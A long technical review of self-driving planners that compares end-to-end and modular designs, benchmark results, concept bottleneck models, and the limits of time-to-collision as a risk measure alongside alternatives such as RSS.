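| True objects and lanes | 0.647 |
| Images, through learned features | 0.574 |
| Images, through estimated objects and lanes | 0.361 |
| Images, copying human drivers | 0.206 |

The gap between 0.574 and 0.361 favours the end-to-end design. It mainly supports the complaint that modules pass on mistakes, since errors in the modular version's list made it drive worse. It isn't evidence about brake lights, because the self-play policy had no brake-light information either and drove best of all. The team also made the test harsh for the modular design by freezing a policy that had only seen perfect inputs and that they describe as sensitive to noise. A planner trained on imperfect lists might have recovered some of the loss.

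The last row weakens the case for end-to-end learning, because the network that copied human drivers was end-to-end by any definition and did worse than the modular version. In this experiment, the source of the training signal mattered at least as much as the interface.

### A planner that scores paths

Many of the strongest end-to-end planners still use engineered quantities, but as training targets rather than inputs. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the design that won the first NAVSIM challenge against 142 other teams.

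The NVIDIA-led team first built a set of possible paths. They sampled 700,000 four-second paths from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving, grouped similar ones and kept the centre of each group. The larger of their two sets has 8,192 paths, and each path is a list of 40 positions and headings.

Before training, they simulated every path on the menu in every training scene. Using the true positions of everything in the scene, a rule-based scorer rated each path on collisions, staying on the drivable area, time-to-collision, comfort and progress. With roughly 100,000 training scenes, there were about 800 million combinations of path and scene.

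The network never receives those true positions. It takes in camera images and laser readings, turns them into learned features, and compares each path on the menu with those features. Separate output heads then estimate the mark that the rules would have given. Training penalises wrong estimates with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{m,i}\Big[\hat{S}_i^m \log S_i^m + (1-\hat{S}_i^m)\log(1-S_i^m)\Big]$$

where *Ŝ* is the rule-based mark for path *i* on measure *m* and *S* is the network's estimate. If the rules give a path 1 for time-to-collision, an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.3. Another head estimates how closely each path resembles what the human driver did.

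On the road there are no true positions and no rule-based marks, only the estimates. The planner combines them into a cost for each path and drives the cheapest:

$$\text{cost} = -\big(w_1\log S^{im} + w_2\log S^{NC} + w_3\log S^{DAC} + w_4\log(5S^{TTC}+2S^{C}+5S^{EP})\big)$$

Here *im* is the resemblance to human driving, and the other labels come from NAVSIM: no at-fault collision, drivable area compliance, time-to-collision, comfort and progress. The developers tuned the weights by search, which put the weight on human resemblance between 0.01 and 0.1 and the weight on the last term between 1 and 10, so the rules count for much more than imitation.

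Suppose again that the car is closing on a slower leader, and that it can either hold its speed or ease off. The network scores holding speed at 0.95 for collisions, 0.30 for TTC, and 1 for both comfort and progress. It scores easing off at 0.99, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80. Suppose also that the two paths tie on drivable area and human resemblance, so those terms cancel. With *w₂* = 0.5 and *w₄* = 5, holding speed has a cost of −10.7 and easing off has a cost of −11.8. The car picks the lower cost, so it eases off. If holding speed had also scored 0.95 for TTC, its cost would have been −12.3 and the car would have held its speed. An auditor could tell from the log that the TTC estimate decided the choice, but not what gap and closing speed were behind the 0.30.

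The separate heads also improved the driving. When the team trained the network to predict one overall score instead, its NAVSIM score fell from 83.0 to 80.2. With separate heads, tuning the weights raised the score from 83.0 to 85.7. A planner that only imitated people, using the smaller menu of 4,096 paths, scored 79.7. Filtering its paths with detected objects added 0.2 points, while learning the rule-based marks from sensor features added 2.9. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument that filtering on perception outputs can lose information. But Hydra-MDP also learned from millions of simulated marks, which may account for the whole difference.

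Later planners build on the same idea. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents one called GTRS. GTRS trains its scorer on 16,384 paths and hides half of them at each step so that the scorer learns to score unfamiliar ones. While driving, it adds 100 paths generated for the current scene. Picking one of the generated paths at random gave a score of 25.6 on NAVSIM's harder test, and using the scorer to pick gave 36.7. Researchers have since examined what GTRS's features encode.

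In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) let users adjust the weights at driving time, so one trained network can favour comfort or progress. Their scorer receives the candidate path and the scene but none of the other information the path generator used. An auditor could therefore give it a path of their own and read the six scores.

### How the PDM score works

The marks come from the PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model behind the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. If *w₁* is 0 and the other weights are 1, Hydra-MDP picks the path with the highest estimate of NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP), which is 12 times the PDM score.

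*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains how the evaluator computes the terms. The evaluator simulates the planned path for four seconds while all other road users repeat their recorded motion. A collision with a road user sets NC to 0, and one with a static object sets it to 0.5. Collisions while the car is standing still don't count, nor do some in which another vehicle hits it from behind. Leaving the drivable area sets DAC to 0. Comfort depends on whether the path stays within limits for acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

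The time-to-collision (TTC) term is also pass or fail. At each step, the evaluator projects the car forward at constant speed and heading, and the plan gets 0 if the TTC ever drops below a fixed threshold. If the threshold were one second, a plan with a minimum TTC of 1.1 seconds would get the same full score as one that never went below 10 seconds. A network trained on these scores learns to estimate whether a plan clears the threshold.

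The benchmark scores a plan's progress relative to that of PDM-Closed, a planner built on hand-written rules. If PDM-Closed finds a safe way to cover 20 m and the plan covers 15 m, the plan's progress score is 0.75. Those rules therefore define good progress for every camera-based planner on the benchmark.

This standard explains why human drivers score only 94.8 out of 100. They get full marks on almost everything except progress, where they average 87.5. Progress is worth five twelfths of the score, so this shortfall accounts for all 5.2 points they lose. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged sub-scores through the formula, but doing so works here because NC and DAC are 1 in all the human drives. The human record is also cleaner than it would be in a random sample, because the benchmark's makers removed scenes in which the recorded driver scored below 80.

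### Which planners drive better

For a while, the best evidence favoured engineered inputs combined with hand-written rules. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge and remained competitive with learned planners that had the same kind of input. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, collects results from nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, which gives all planners true object positions. On the standard set of scenarios with reacting traffic, PDM-Closed scores 92.1, and the best learned planner that used human demonstrations scores 87.7.

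Camera-based planners had little evidence to counter this, because their good results came from open-loop tests, the kind a small network had passed with no view of the road. About three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, the usual test set, involve driving straight ahead. *NAVSIM* removed easy scenes to address this. Before the filtering, a car that held its speed and heading scored 79, compared with 91 for human drivers. Afterwards, it scored about 21. A network given only the car's speed, acceleration and navigation goal scored 65.6, and the camera-based planners of the time scored about 84.

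Reinforcement learning then outperformed rule-based planning. Xiaomi's DriveRL takes up to 96 road users and 256 map elements as numerical inputs, and it learned by driving in simulation, without imitation. It scores 94.3 on one nuPlan set and 89.2 on a harder one, compared with 92.1 and 75.2 for PDM-Closed. This result still favors engineered inputs, but not readable planners, since DriveRL has 5.7 million parameters.

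Camera-based planners have nearly caught up. In the table below, planners with "true objects" receive the exact positions of other road users from the dataset or simulator. The hard test is from NAVSIM's second version, which adds traffic lights and lane keeping to the score and tests planners from shifted starting positions.

| Planner | Input | NAVSIM | NAVSIM hard test | HUGSim, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
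| PDM-Closed | True objects | 89.1 | 56.6 | – |
| DriveRL | True objects | 95.8 | 55.6 | – |
| TerraTransfer++ teacher | True objects | 95.9 | 62.1 to 65.6 | 0.562 |
| DriveSTA-Scale | Cameras | 95.6 | – | – |
| TerraTransfer++ student | Cameras | 95.5 | 59.4 | 0.548 |
| DriveZero-Scale | Cameras | 95.3 | 57.1 | – |
| Human driver | – | 94.8 | – | – |

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) present DriveSTA-Scale in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*. Xiong and colleagues built separate versions of the TerraTransfer++ planners for planning and for closed-loop driving. *OSWAM* (2026) reports a planner that ties with the human driver at 90.3 on a version of the second NAVSIM score that uses ordinary scenes.

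The best planners with true object data still beat the best camera-based ones, but only slightly. The leaders' scores on the main NAVSIM test are too close to rank them with confidence. When the benchmark's makers trained one older planner three times with different random seeds, its score varied by about half a point. PDM-Closed now scores below the leading camera-based planners on both NAVSIM tests, although the Hydra-MDP team warned that NAVSIM's version of it may brake inconsistently and score too low.

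DriveRL and the camera-based DriveZero-Scale, which come from the same team, differ by only half a point overall, but the gap in safety is larger. DriveRL loses 0.2% of the available collision marks and DriveZero-Scale loses 0.8%, which on a test of about 12,000 scenes is equivalent to roughly 25 collisions against 100. DriveRL fails on time-to-collision in 0.9% of scenes and DriveZero-Scale in 2.7%. The camera-based planner makes up much of the difference by scoring higher on progress. It also beats the human score by covering more ground in four seconds while hitting more things, so a better-than-human score on this benchmark shouldn't reassure anyone assembling a safety case.

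The leading planners DriveZero and DriveSTA are also trained on scores for the same six components that the benchmark uses. The TerraTransfer++ student has no scoring heads and follows the single plan it generates, though its teacher chose among 16 plans by collision, time-to-collision (TTC) and progress. The student passes the TTC check in only 92.2% of scenes, compared with 97.3% for DriveZero-Scale, but has a higher total score.

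Closed-loop results are more informative but also have problems. The TerraTransfer++ student's score of 0.548 came after extra training on 300,000 images from HUGSim's reconstructions, including the scenes used for testing. Without that extra training, it scored 0.574 on the nuScenes portion against the teacher's 0.647, which is probably a better indication of how much performance drops when a policy relies on cameras in unfamiliar places. HUGSim's most extreme scenarios include cars that hit the tested vehicle whatever it does, and a policy that only accelerates straight ahead outscores every policy that reacts. Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for these systems, is no more reliable. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort measure mostly reflects how long a car stands still, and that flaws in its navigation signal make scores under the default protocol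 incomparable across models.

The scores with true object data show what engineered inputs could achieve with perfect perception. The score fell to 0.361 when the objects were estimated, which shows how much perception errors can reduce performance. On current evidence, a compact list of objects contains nearly everything a planner needs for these benchmarks, and the difficulty is producing an accurate list from images.

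Learning from engineered inputs also still takes less compute. Xiong and colleagues' self-play policy covered 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors, and rendering camera images at every step would have been about 6,000 times slower. Their camera-based student and Xiaomi's each learned to drive from a teacher whose inputs were only objects and lanes, so neither could learn from its teacher how to respond to brake lights. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and say that copying human drivers remains useful for such cues.

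### Developers who keep some structure

General Motors accepts much of the end-to-end argument. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), the company's director of onboard autonomy, grants that end-to-end systems generalise well, learn from unlabelled driving and avoid a bottleneck between perception and behaviour. He objects that they need a great deal of data, that engineers can't easily inspect them, and that without clear boundaries between components they are hard to test and certify. He doesn't think adding limits around an end-to-end network is enough, because people still can't follow what happens inside it.

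GM's alternative, which it calls compound AI, starts with a shared network that processes the sensor data. One branch turns its output into a map and tracks of other road users, both of which people can read. Another part generates the path, and guardrails check it against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal says this makes behaviour explainable to engineers and regulators, but gives no measurements.

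The path generator receives the readable tracks and map together with the shared network's learned features. The design does this to preserve information that a list of tracks would discard. As with UniAD, the car can therefore brake for a reason that doesn't appear in the readable outputs. GM has regained some of the benefits of a modular stack, but the ability to trace a decision least of all.

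Waymo, which has published research on an end-to-end model called EMMA, takes a similar position. When Yoshida asked whether the company was using EMMA on the road, a spokesperson avoided a direct answer and said that "to guarantee safety and performance at scale, pure E2E models aren't enough". Waymo said it combines the efficiency of end-to-end learning with its "rich semantic understanding" of scenes. Waymo's robotaxi record is evidence that a structured system can drive well, but it doesn't show that a pure end-to-end system couldn't.

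Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, and can train them together. Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of its mobility business, says it is an advantage that the interfaces between the blocks adapt during training. When someone at an industry conference in Vienna asked how interpretable those interfaces are, he had no clear answer. Koopman wants a middle layer that people can "wiretap", which only works if the values in that layer keep their meaning. But joint training rewards whatever improves the plan, even if a value labelled "speed" stops being exactly a speed.

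## The case for named concepts inside a learned network

Under joint training, a middle layer stays readable only if something ties its values to their labels. To build a concept bottleneck model, people name a set of concepts, such as "cyclist near", and label examples of each. Part of the training then ties the middle layer to these labels by training it to predict the concepts from images. The network has to make its decision from those predictions alone.

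Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its standard form. A function *g* turns the input *x*, such as a camera image, into concept values *c = g(x)*. A second function *f* computes the decision *y* from those values:

$$y = f(c) = f(g(x))$$

Programs for recognising faces and animals already used this idea in 2009, before end-to-end networks overtook them in accuracy, and DeepDriving's layer of driving measurements worked in much the same way. Koh and colleagues later offered a simple way to convert a modern network, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and penalising wrong concept predictions during training. The function *g* can then remain a large, opaque network while *f* is small enough to read.

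### Braking with three concepts

Suppose a policy has three concepts, each with a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and a linear layer that converts them into braking in m/s²:

$$\text{braking} = 2\cdot\text{close} + 5\cdot\text{stopped} + 1\cdot\text{cyclist}$$

Here "close" stands for "vehicle close ahead", "stopped" for "vehicle stopped" and "cyclist" for "cyclist near". At dusk, the car comes up behind a broken-down van and brakes too gently. An auditor finds each concept's contribution by multiplying its logged value by its weight.

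| Concept | Weight | Logged value | Contribution | Corrected value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle close ahead | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Vehicle stopped | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Cyclist near | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Braking (m/s²)** | | | **2.5** | | **7.0** |

The video shows that the van was stationary, so the auditor changes 0.1 to 1 and recomputes the decision, which is called an intervention. Braking rises from 2.5 to 7.0 m/s², so the decision layer would have braked hard if it had received the right value. The fault is therefore in *g*. If the corrected braking had still been too weak, the fault would have been in the decision layer's weights.

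The linear layer also allows short proofs. No contribution can be negative, so the policy brakes at 4 m/s² or more whenever the value for "vehicle stopped" is at least 0.8. As with engineered inputs, such a proof only helps if the value is right. Reading the weights can also reveal a bad rule before anyone drives the car. A van parked in a side street counts as a stopped vehicle, so it would add 5 m/s² of braking in an empty lane. The designers would have to redefine the concept as "vehicle stopped in this lane" and relabel their examples.

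One correction may not be enough when concepts depend on each other. If the "vehicle" turns out to be a shadow, the auditor also has to set "close" and "stopped" to zero. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that learn how concepts correlate and use this to update the other concepts after a correction. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) arrange concepts in a hierarchy, so that removing "animal" also removes "dog".

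### Three ways to train the network

Each training example consists of an image *xᵢ*, its concept labels *cᵢ* and the right decision *yᵢ*. Let *L_Y* measure the error in the decision and *L_C* the error in a concept, with *j* counting the concepts. Independent training fits the two functions separately:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),y_i\big),\qquad \hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_{i,j}L_{C}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)$$

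The decision layer is trained on human labels and receives the network's own estimates only once the system is in use. If people label cyclists only as 0 or 1, the layer is never trained on a value like the 0.6 that *g* may output for a cyclist half hidden by a van.

Sequential training fits *g* first, in the same way, and then trains *f* on its estimates:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

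The decision layer can then compensate for regular errors, such as values that are too low for cyclists at night.

Joint training fits both functions at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

The number λ sets how much concept error counts relative to decision error during training. Suppose that moving the "cyclist near" value away from its label would reduce the decision error by 0.3 and raise the concept error by 0.5. With λ = 1, the move would raise the total error by 0.2, so training discourages it. With λ = 0.01, the increase in concept error adds only 0.005 to the total, so training moves the value away from its label. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary end-to-end network. A small λ also allows leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover.

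### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on two tasks. In one, networks graded the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 x-ray records and ten concepts such as a narrowed joint space. In the other, networks identified 200 bird species, using 11,788 photographs and 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
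|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by at least 2.4 percentage points. Replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the most accurate grades once all ten concepts had been corrected, but slightly less accurate ones without corrections. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly less accurate because the concept values no longer matched their labels.

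The team also tested the bird networks on unfamiliar backgrounds. Each species had appeared against one kind of background during training, and the team shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the independent bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the bottleneck had learned it against many backgrounds. Learning shared concepts could also help a driving policy on an unfamiliar road, although Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes.

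These corrections were simulated, using the dataset's labels in place of an expert's judgment. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people, who sorted either emails into legitimate and fraudulent or photographs of sparrows into two species. Just over a third of those who could change the model's six concepts never did. In the bird task, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. Those who made changes classified 86% of the birds correctly, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. The people who made changes may also have been more motivated, however. Corrections didn't improve accuracy on the emails, where the concepts were vaguer (e.g. "time pressure").

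"Vehicle stopped" is closer to a bird's markings, which are visible, than to "time pressure", which has to be inferred. That is encouraging for using named concepts in driving. But nobody can correct a concept in the half second before a car has to brake, so in a driverless car, interventions are mainly useful to an investigator after the drive.

### Concept bottlenecks for following a car

Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to recorded driving in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*. They had no concept labels, so they asked the language model GPT-3.5 to list traffic scenes in the form "a photo of…", added human-written scene descriptions from the nuScenes dataset, and removed duplicates, which left 643 concepts. A pretrained model that represents images and text in the same way then scored how well each video frame matched each phrase.

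A second network took the sequence of scores and predicted the human driver's steering angle and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The highway data were one-minute sequences of 240 frames from Comma2k19, a set of commutes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The city data were 250 scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes. The team compared the concepts with features from three opaque image networks and with an earlier opaque model called GapFormer. The table gives average errors, with gaps in metres.

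| What the prediction used | Highway gap | Highway steering | City gap | City steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 concepts | 0.97 | 0.70 | 4.21 | 1.89 |
| ResNet features | 3.79 | 0.03 | 26.5 | 5.87 |
| Vision Transformer features | 5.23 | 0.06 | 1.31 | 3.75 |
| CLIP image features | 7.95 | 0.03 | 5.46 | 0.57 |
| GapFormer | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the concept model competitive. It predicted highway gaps better than the three image networks but was far worse at highway steering, perhaps because phrases about traffic contain little information about a car's position in its lane. GapFormer outperformed the concept model on all four measures.

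The results also changed erratically with the number of concepts. The error in the city gap was 0.02 m with 48 concepts picked at random and 4.01 m with 300. Phrases such as "a pedestrian crossing" can't locate a car to within two centimetres. That precision more likely came from the recent history of speed, steering and gap, which the second network also received, so the prediction didn't depend on the concepts alone. If an auditor edits "vehicle in close proximity", the logged gap stays the same and the prediction may hardly change.

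The concepts gave a plausible account of how people drive. Gaps under 10 m were associated with concepts such as "vehicles in close and medium proximity", and gaps over 50 m with a clear view, difficult lighting or night. When crowdworkers checked the three most frequent concepts for short clips, a majority found at least one correct in 94% of nuScenes clips and 90% of highway clips. This is a lenient test, and workers accepted all three concepts in only about a fifth of individual reviews. A concept can also describe the scene correctly without having influenced the prediction.

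### A Pong player that ignored the ball

Named concepts have had more success in video games, where they exposed a previously unknown fault. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing policies called SCoBots, which have two readable layers. The first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The second applies fixed formulas to these properties to compute values such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions based on these values, and VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree. The second layer consists of engineered features, so a driving version could compute time-to-collision there.

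In Pong, the tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The computer opponent is programmed to follow the ball, and the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle is 99.6%. When the team made the opponent invisible but left it in play, the policy's score fell to the level of random moves.

An ordinary deep network trained on the screen image failed in the same way. Heat maps of the areas that mattered to it had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Hiding the opponent would have exposed the failure in this network too, but the idea for that test came from reading the tree. The team fixed the problem simply by removing the opponent from the object list, and the resulting policy could play with or without a visible opponent.

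A driving policy could similarly learn to set off when the car in the next lane does, rather than when the light turns green. It would still pass every test in which the other driver obeys the light.

Across nine Atari games, SCoBots did about as well as, or better than, deep networks trained for the same number of frames. People had pruned irrelevant concepts and, in some games, added rewards. In Kangaroo, policies collected points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue the young kangaroo, until the team rewarded progress towards it. SCoBots also took their objects from the game's memory rather than from the image. When the team simulated imperfect vision by dropping 5% of objects and blurring positions by a few pixels, the neural-network versions did noticeably worse in only one game. Road scenes are much harder to perceive than Atari screens, so this is weak evidence about the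 effect of perception errors in traffic.

### What the labels cost

Real roads have no game memory from which to copy the concepts. If people labelled 20 concepts in each of the 1.83 million frames that Xiong and colleagues used to train their camera policies, at five seconds per concept, the labelling would take about 51,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. Software could label some concepts, such as "vehicle close ahead", from a measured distance and a threshold, but "cyclist about to turn" would probably need a person.

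In reinforcement learning, the policy also keeps reaching new situations as it improves. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) designed *LICORICE* to label only the most useful ones. They run the current policy and keep frames that are well spaced in time, since neighbouring frames are almost identical. Several concept predictors then label these frames, and the researchers request correct labels for the ones on which the predictors disagree most. They train *g* on the new labels, freeze it, train *f* by reinforcement learning and repeat the cycle with the improved policy.

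This took 300 to 500 labels in three simple games, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. An earlier method that labelled every frame used between 1 and 15 million. The new policies still earned nearly the maximum reward in all five games. Ye and colleagues took the correct labels from the games themselves, so they didn't measure how human labelling mistakes would affect the result.

They also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, as the labeller. With its labels, the policies reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid games but less than 25% in the other three. Some Pong concepts depend on motion, which a single frame doesn't show. The driving concept "vehicle stopped" also depends on motion. Newer models may well do better, and *CDE* (2025) tries to make policies less sensitive to labelling errors by treating a model's output as noisy training data rather than as a direct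 input.

Poor concept labels are hard to detect from a network's final decisions. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared machine labels with human ones on three sets of images. For birds, 97% of the best labeller's positive labels were right, and it found 90% of the concepts present. For computer-generated images of coloured shapes, the best labeller overall scored about 30% on both measures. Some networks trained on poor labels still gave good final answers.

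Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, measured the problem and reduced it. On the coloured shapes, one network trained on machine labels scored 0.96 out of 1 for its answers but 0.57 for its concepts. The team then took correct labels for 340 of the 48,000 training images and used a pretrained image model to extend them to similar images. The concept score rose to 0.91, compared with 0.99 when every image had correct labels. Their method also gave more accurate concepts than machine labelling did for faces, birds and skin lesions. If driving scenes behaved similarly, labelling 1% of the frames in the earlier example might be enough, and would take about 500 hours.

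Developers can sometimes add named concepts to a network that has already been trained. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes how to turn a layer of a trained network into a concept bottleneck using a small labelled subset of the data. Researchers have also fitted a concept layer, the Concept-Wrapper Network, to an existing driving planner.

### Whether the list is complete enough to drive by

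A network with named concepts must base its decisions on a few values that an auditor can read and change, as with engineered inputs. It can also recognise things in images that nobody can define with a formula, as end-to-end networks do. However, labelled examples define each concept, so no measuring instrument can check a value of 0.9 for "vehicle close ahead", and two people may disagree about what counts as close.

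The position also depends on the concept list containing everything the car needs to drive safely, but a concept list can lose information just as an object list can. A mattress on the road could leave all three concepts in the braking example at zero. The car wouldn't brake, and an auditor checking the concepts would find that all three values were correct.

Concepts for rare hazards are hard to add. The x-ray data came with 18 clinical concepts, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were each absent from at least 95% of the images. The network had too few examples to learn them, and including them made its grades less accurate. A person lying in the road is far rarer in driving data than these concepts were in the x-rays, and far more important to detect.

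Some scenes also don't fit into a list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues give the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as an example, and a road layout or a temporary diversion could be similarly hard to list. Designers can add a side channel that carries learned features past the concepts to the decision, as GM's design does. This may restore the missing information, but it undermines interventions because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the side channel may still carry the network's uncorrected version of a concept after someone corrects it.

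Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that object lists can be complete enough for current benchmarks, but these lists are long. DriveRL's can run to hundreds of entries, while Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading people. Nobody has yet shown that a list a person can take in at a glance is enough for driving in dense traffic.

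## Whether an engineered feature measures the danger it is named for

A short list of inputs only helps an auditor if each input measures what it is named for. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the obvious one to examine because so much depends on it. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant way to quantify driving risk. NAVSIM and nuPlan use it to score plans, planners such as Hydra-MDP learn from those scores, and UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping contains a TTC formula. A flaw in TTC therefore affects some camera-based planners as well as planners that take it as an input.

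### Where time-to-collision misleads

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a 15 m gap. The closing speed is zero, so the time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does nothing, the gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × t² metres in t seconds and reaches zero after about 2.2 seconds. The follower hits the leader at a relative speed of 13.4 m/s (48 km/h).

TTC also responds slowly to the change. Half a second after the leader starts braking, the gap is 14.25 m and the closing speed is 3 m/s, which gives a TTC of 4.75 seconds, but the cars are actually 1.7 seconds from impact. A controller that brakes at 6 m/s² once TTC falls to 2 seconds would start braking a full second after the leader does. Both cars would then slow at the same rate, so the gap would keep closing at 6 m/s and the follower would hit the leader two seconds later. The earlier algebraic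 proof that this rule is safe assumes that the leader holds its speed.

When the closing speed is low, a small error in measuring it can change TTC a great deal. If the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 1 m/s, give or take 0.5 m/s, TTC is anywhere from 20 to 60 seconds. This makes no difference to a rule that brakes at 2 seconds, but it could matter to a learned policy that takes TTC as an input, because the input may jump by 40 seconds when nothing on the road has changed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the same error leaves TTC between 2.9 and 3.2 seconds.

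TTC also does not measure severity. A gap of 4 m closing at 2 m/s and a gap of 40 m closing at 20 m/s both give a TTC of 2 seconds, but the second collision would involve a hundred times as much energy.

The car-following formula gives no value for a cyclist approaching from the side. Two-dimensional TTC extends it by moving the outlines of both road users forward at their current velocities and finding when they overlap. If the cyclist is about to pass just behind the car, the outlines never overlap, so TTC is infinite despite the near miss. Cheng and colleagues describe the opposite error in a recorded merge at an intersection, where one car slowed to let another in. Two-dimensional TTC kept falling until the conflict was almost over, reaching 1.64 seconds, and then jumped to infinity.

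None of these formulas covers a child hidden behind a parked van. A planner can also lack an input for a whole class of road user, as one did for cyclists.

### Repairs and what they assume

The simplest fix is to include the leader's acceleration. In the 15 m case, this gives 2.2 seconds as soon as the leader brakes, but the value is still infinite a moment earlier. *PRISMA* (2023), which proposes a probabilistic risk measure, lists a variant that calculates TTC for a leader braking at a constant rate. Applied to hypothetical braking, this variant can give 2.2 seconds before anyone brakes. However, someone has to choose the rate, and at 3 m/s² the result would be 3.2 seconds.

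Another option is to calculate the braking needed to avoid a crash. If the leader holds its speed, this is

$$\text{required deceleration} = \frac{(\text{closing speed})^2}{2\times\text{gap}}$$

Required deceleration distinguishes the two cases with a TTC of 2 seconds, giving 0.5 m/s² for one and 5 m/s² for the other. But *PRISMA* points out that it measures risk only when compared with what the brakes can do. A car can easily brake at 5 m/s² on dry asphalt, but not on ice. *Optimizing Collision Warnings* (2026) criticizes TTC on similar grounds and proposes a "time to brake" that accounts for the delay and strength of a particular car's brakes. In the 15 m case, required deceleration is zero, which gives no more warning than an infinite TTC.

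Post-encroachment time suits crossing paths better. *HERMES* (2026), which credits the measure to Cooper in 1984, defines it as the time between one road user leaving a conflict point and another arriving there. If a car clears the point half a second before a cyclist reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 0.5 seconds, even if two-dimensional TTC was infinite throughout. Because the value can't be measured until the second road user arrives, researchers can use it to find near misses in recorded traffic, but a policy can't use it as an input.

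Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from what the leader might do next. Their model, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In its worst case for car-following, the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower speeds up during its response time, ρ, and only then starts to brake. The smallest safe gap is

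$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right)$$

where *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

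In the 15 m case, both speeds are 20 m/s. Suppose the response time is half a second and the follower may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It then covers 10.25 m before it brakes and reaches 21 m/s. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the follower needs another 36.75 m to stop and the leader needs 33.3 m, so the smallest safe gap is 13.7 m. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Leader's hardest braking | Follower's guaranteed braking | Smallest safe gap | Is 15 m safe? |
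|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 13.7 m | Yes |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | No |
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 32.0 m | No |
| Stops instantly | 6 m/s² | 47.0 m | No |

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the follower to brake at the guaranteed rate after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower who does this never hits the leader from behind if the leader doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formally verified versions for cars travelling in the same direction and for oncoming cars.

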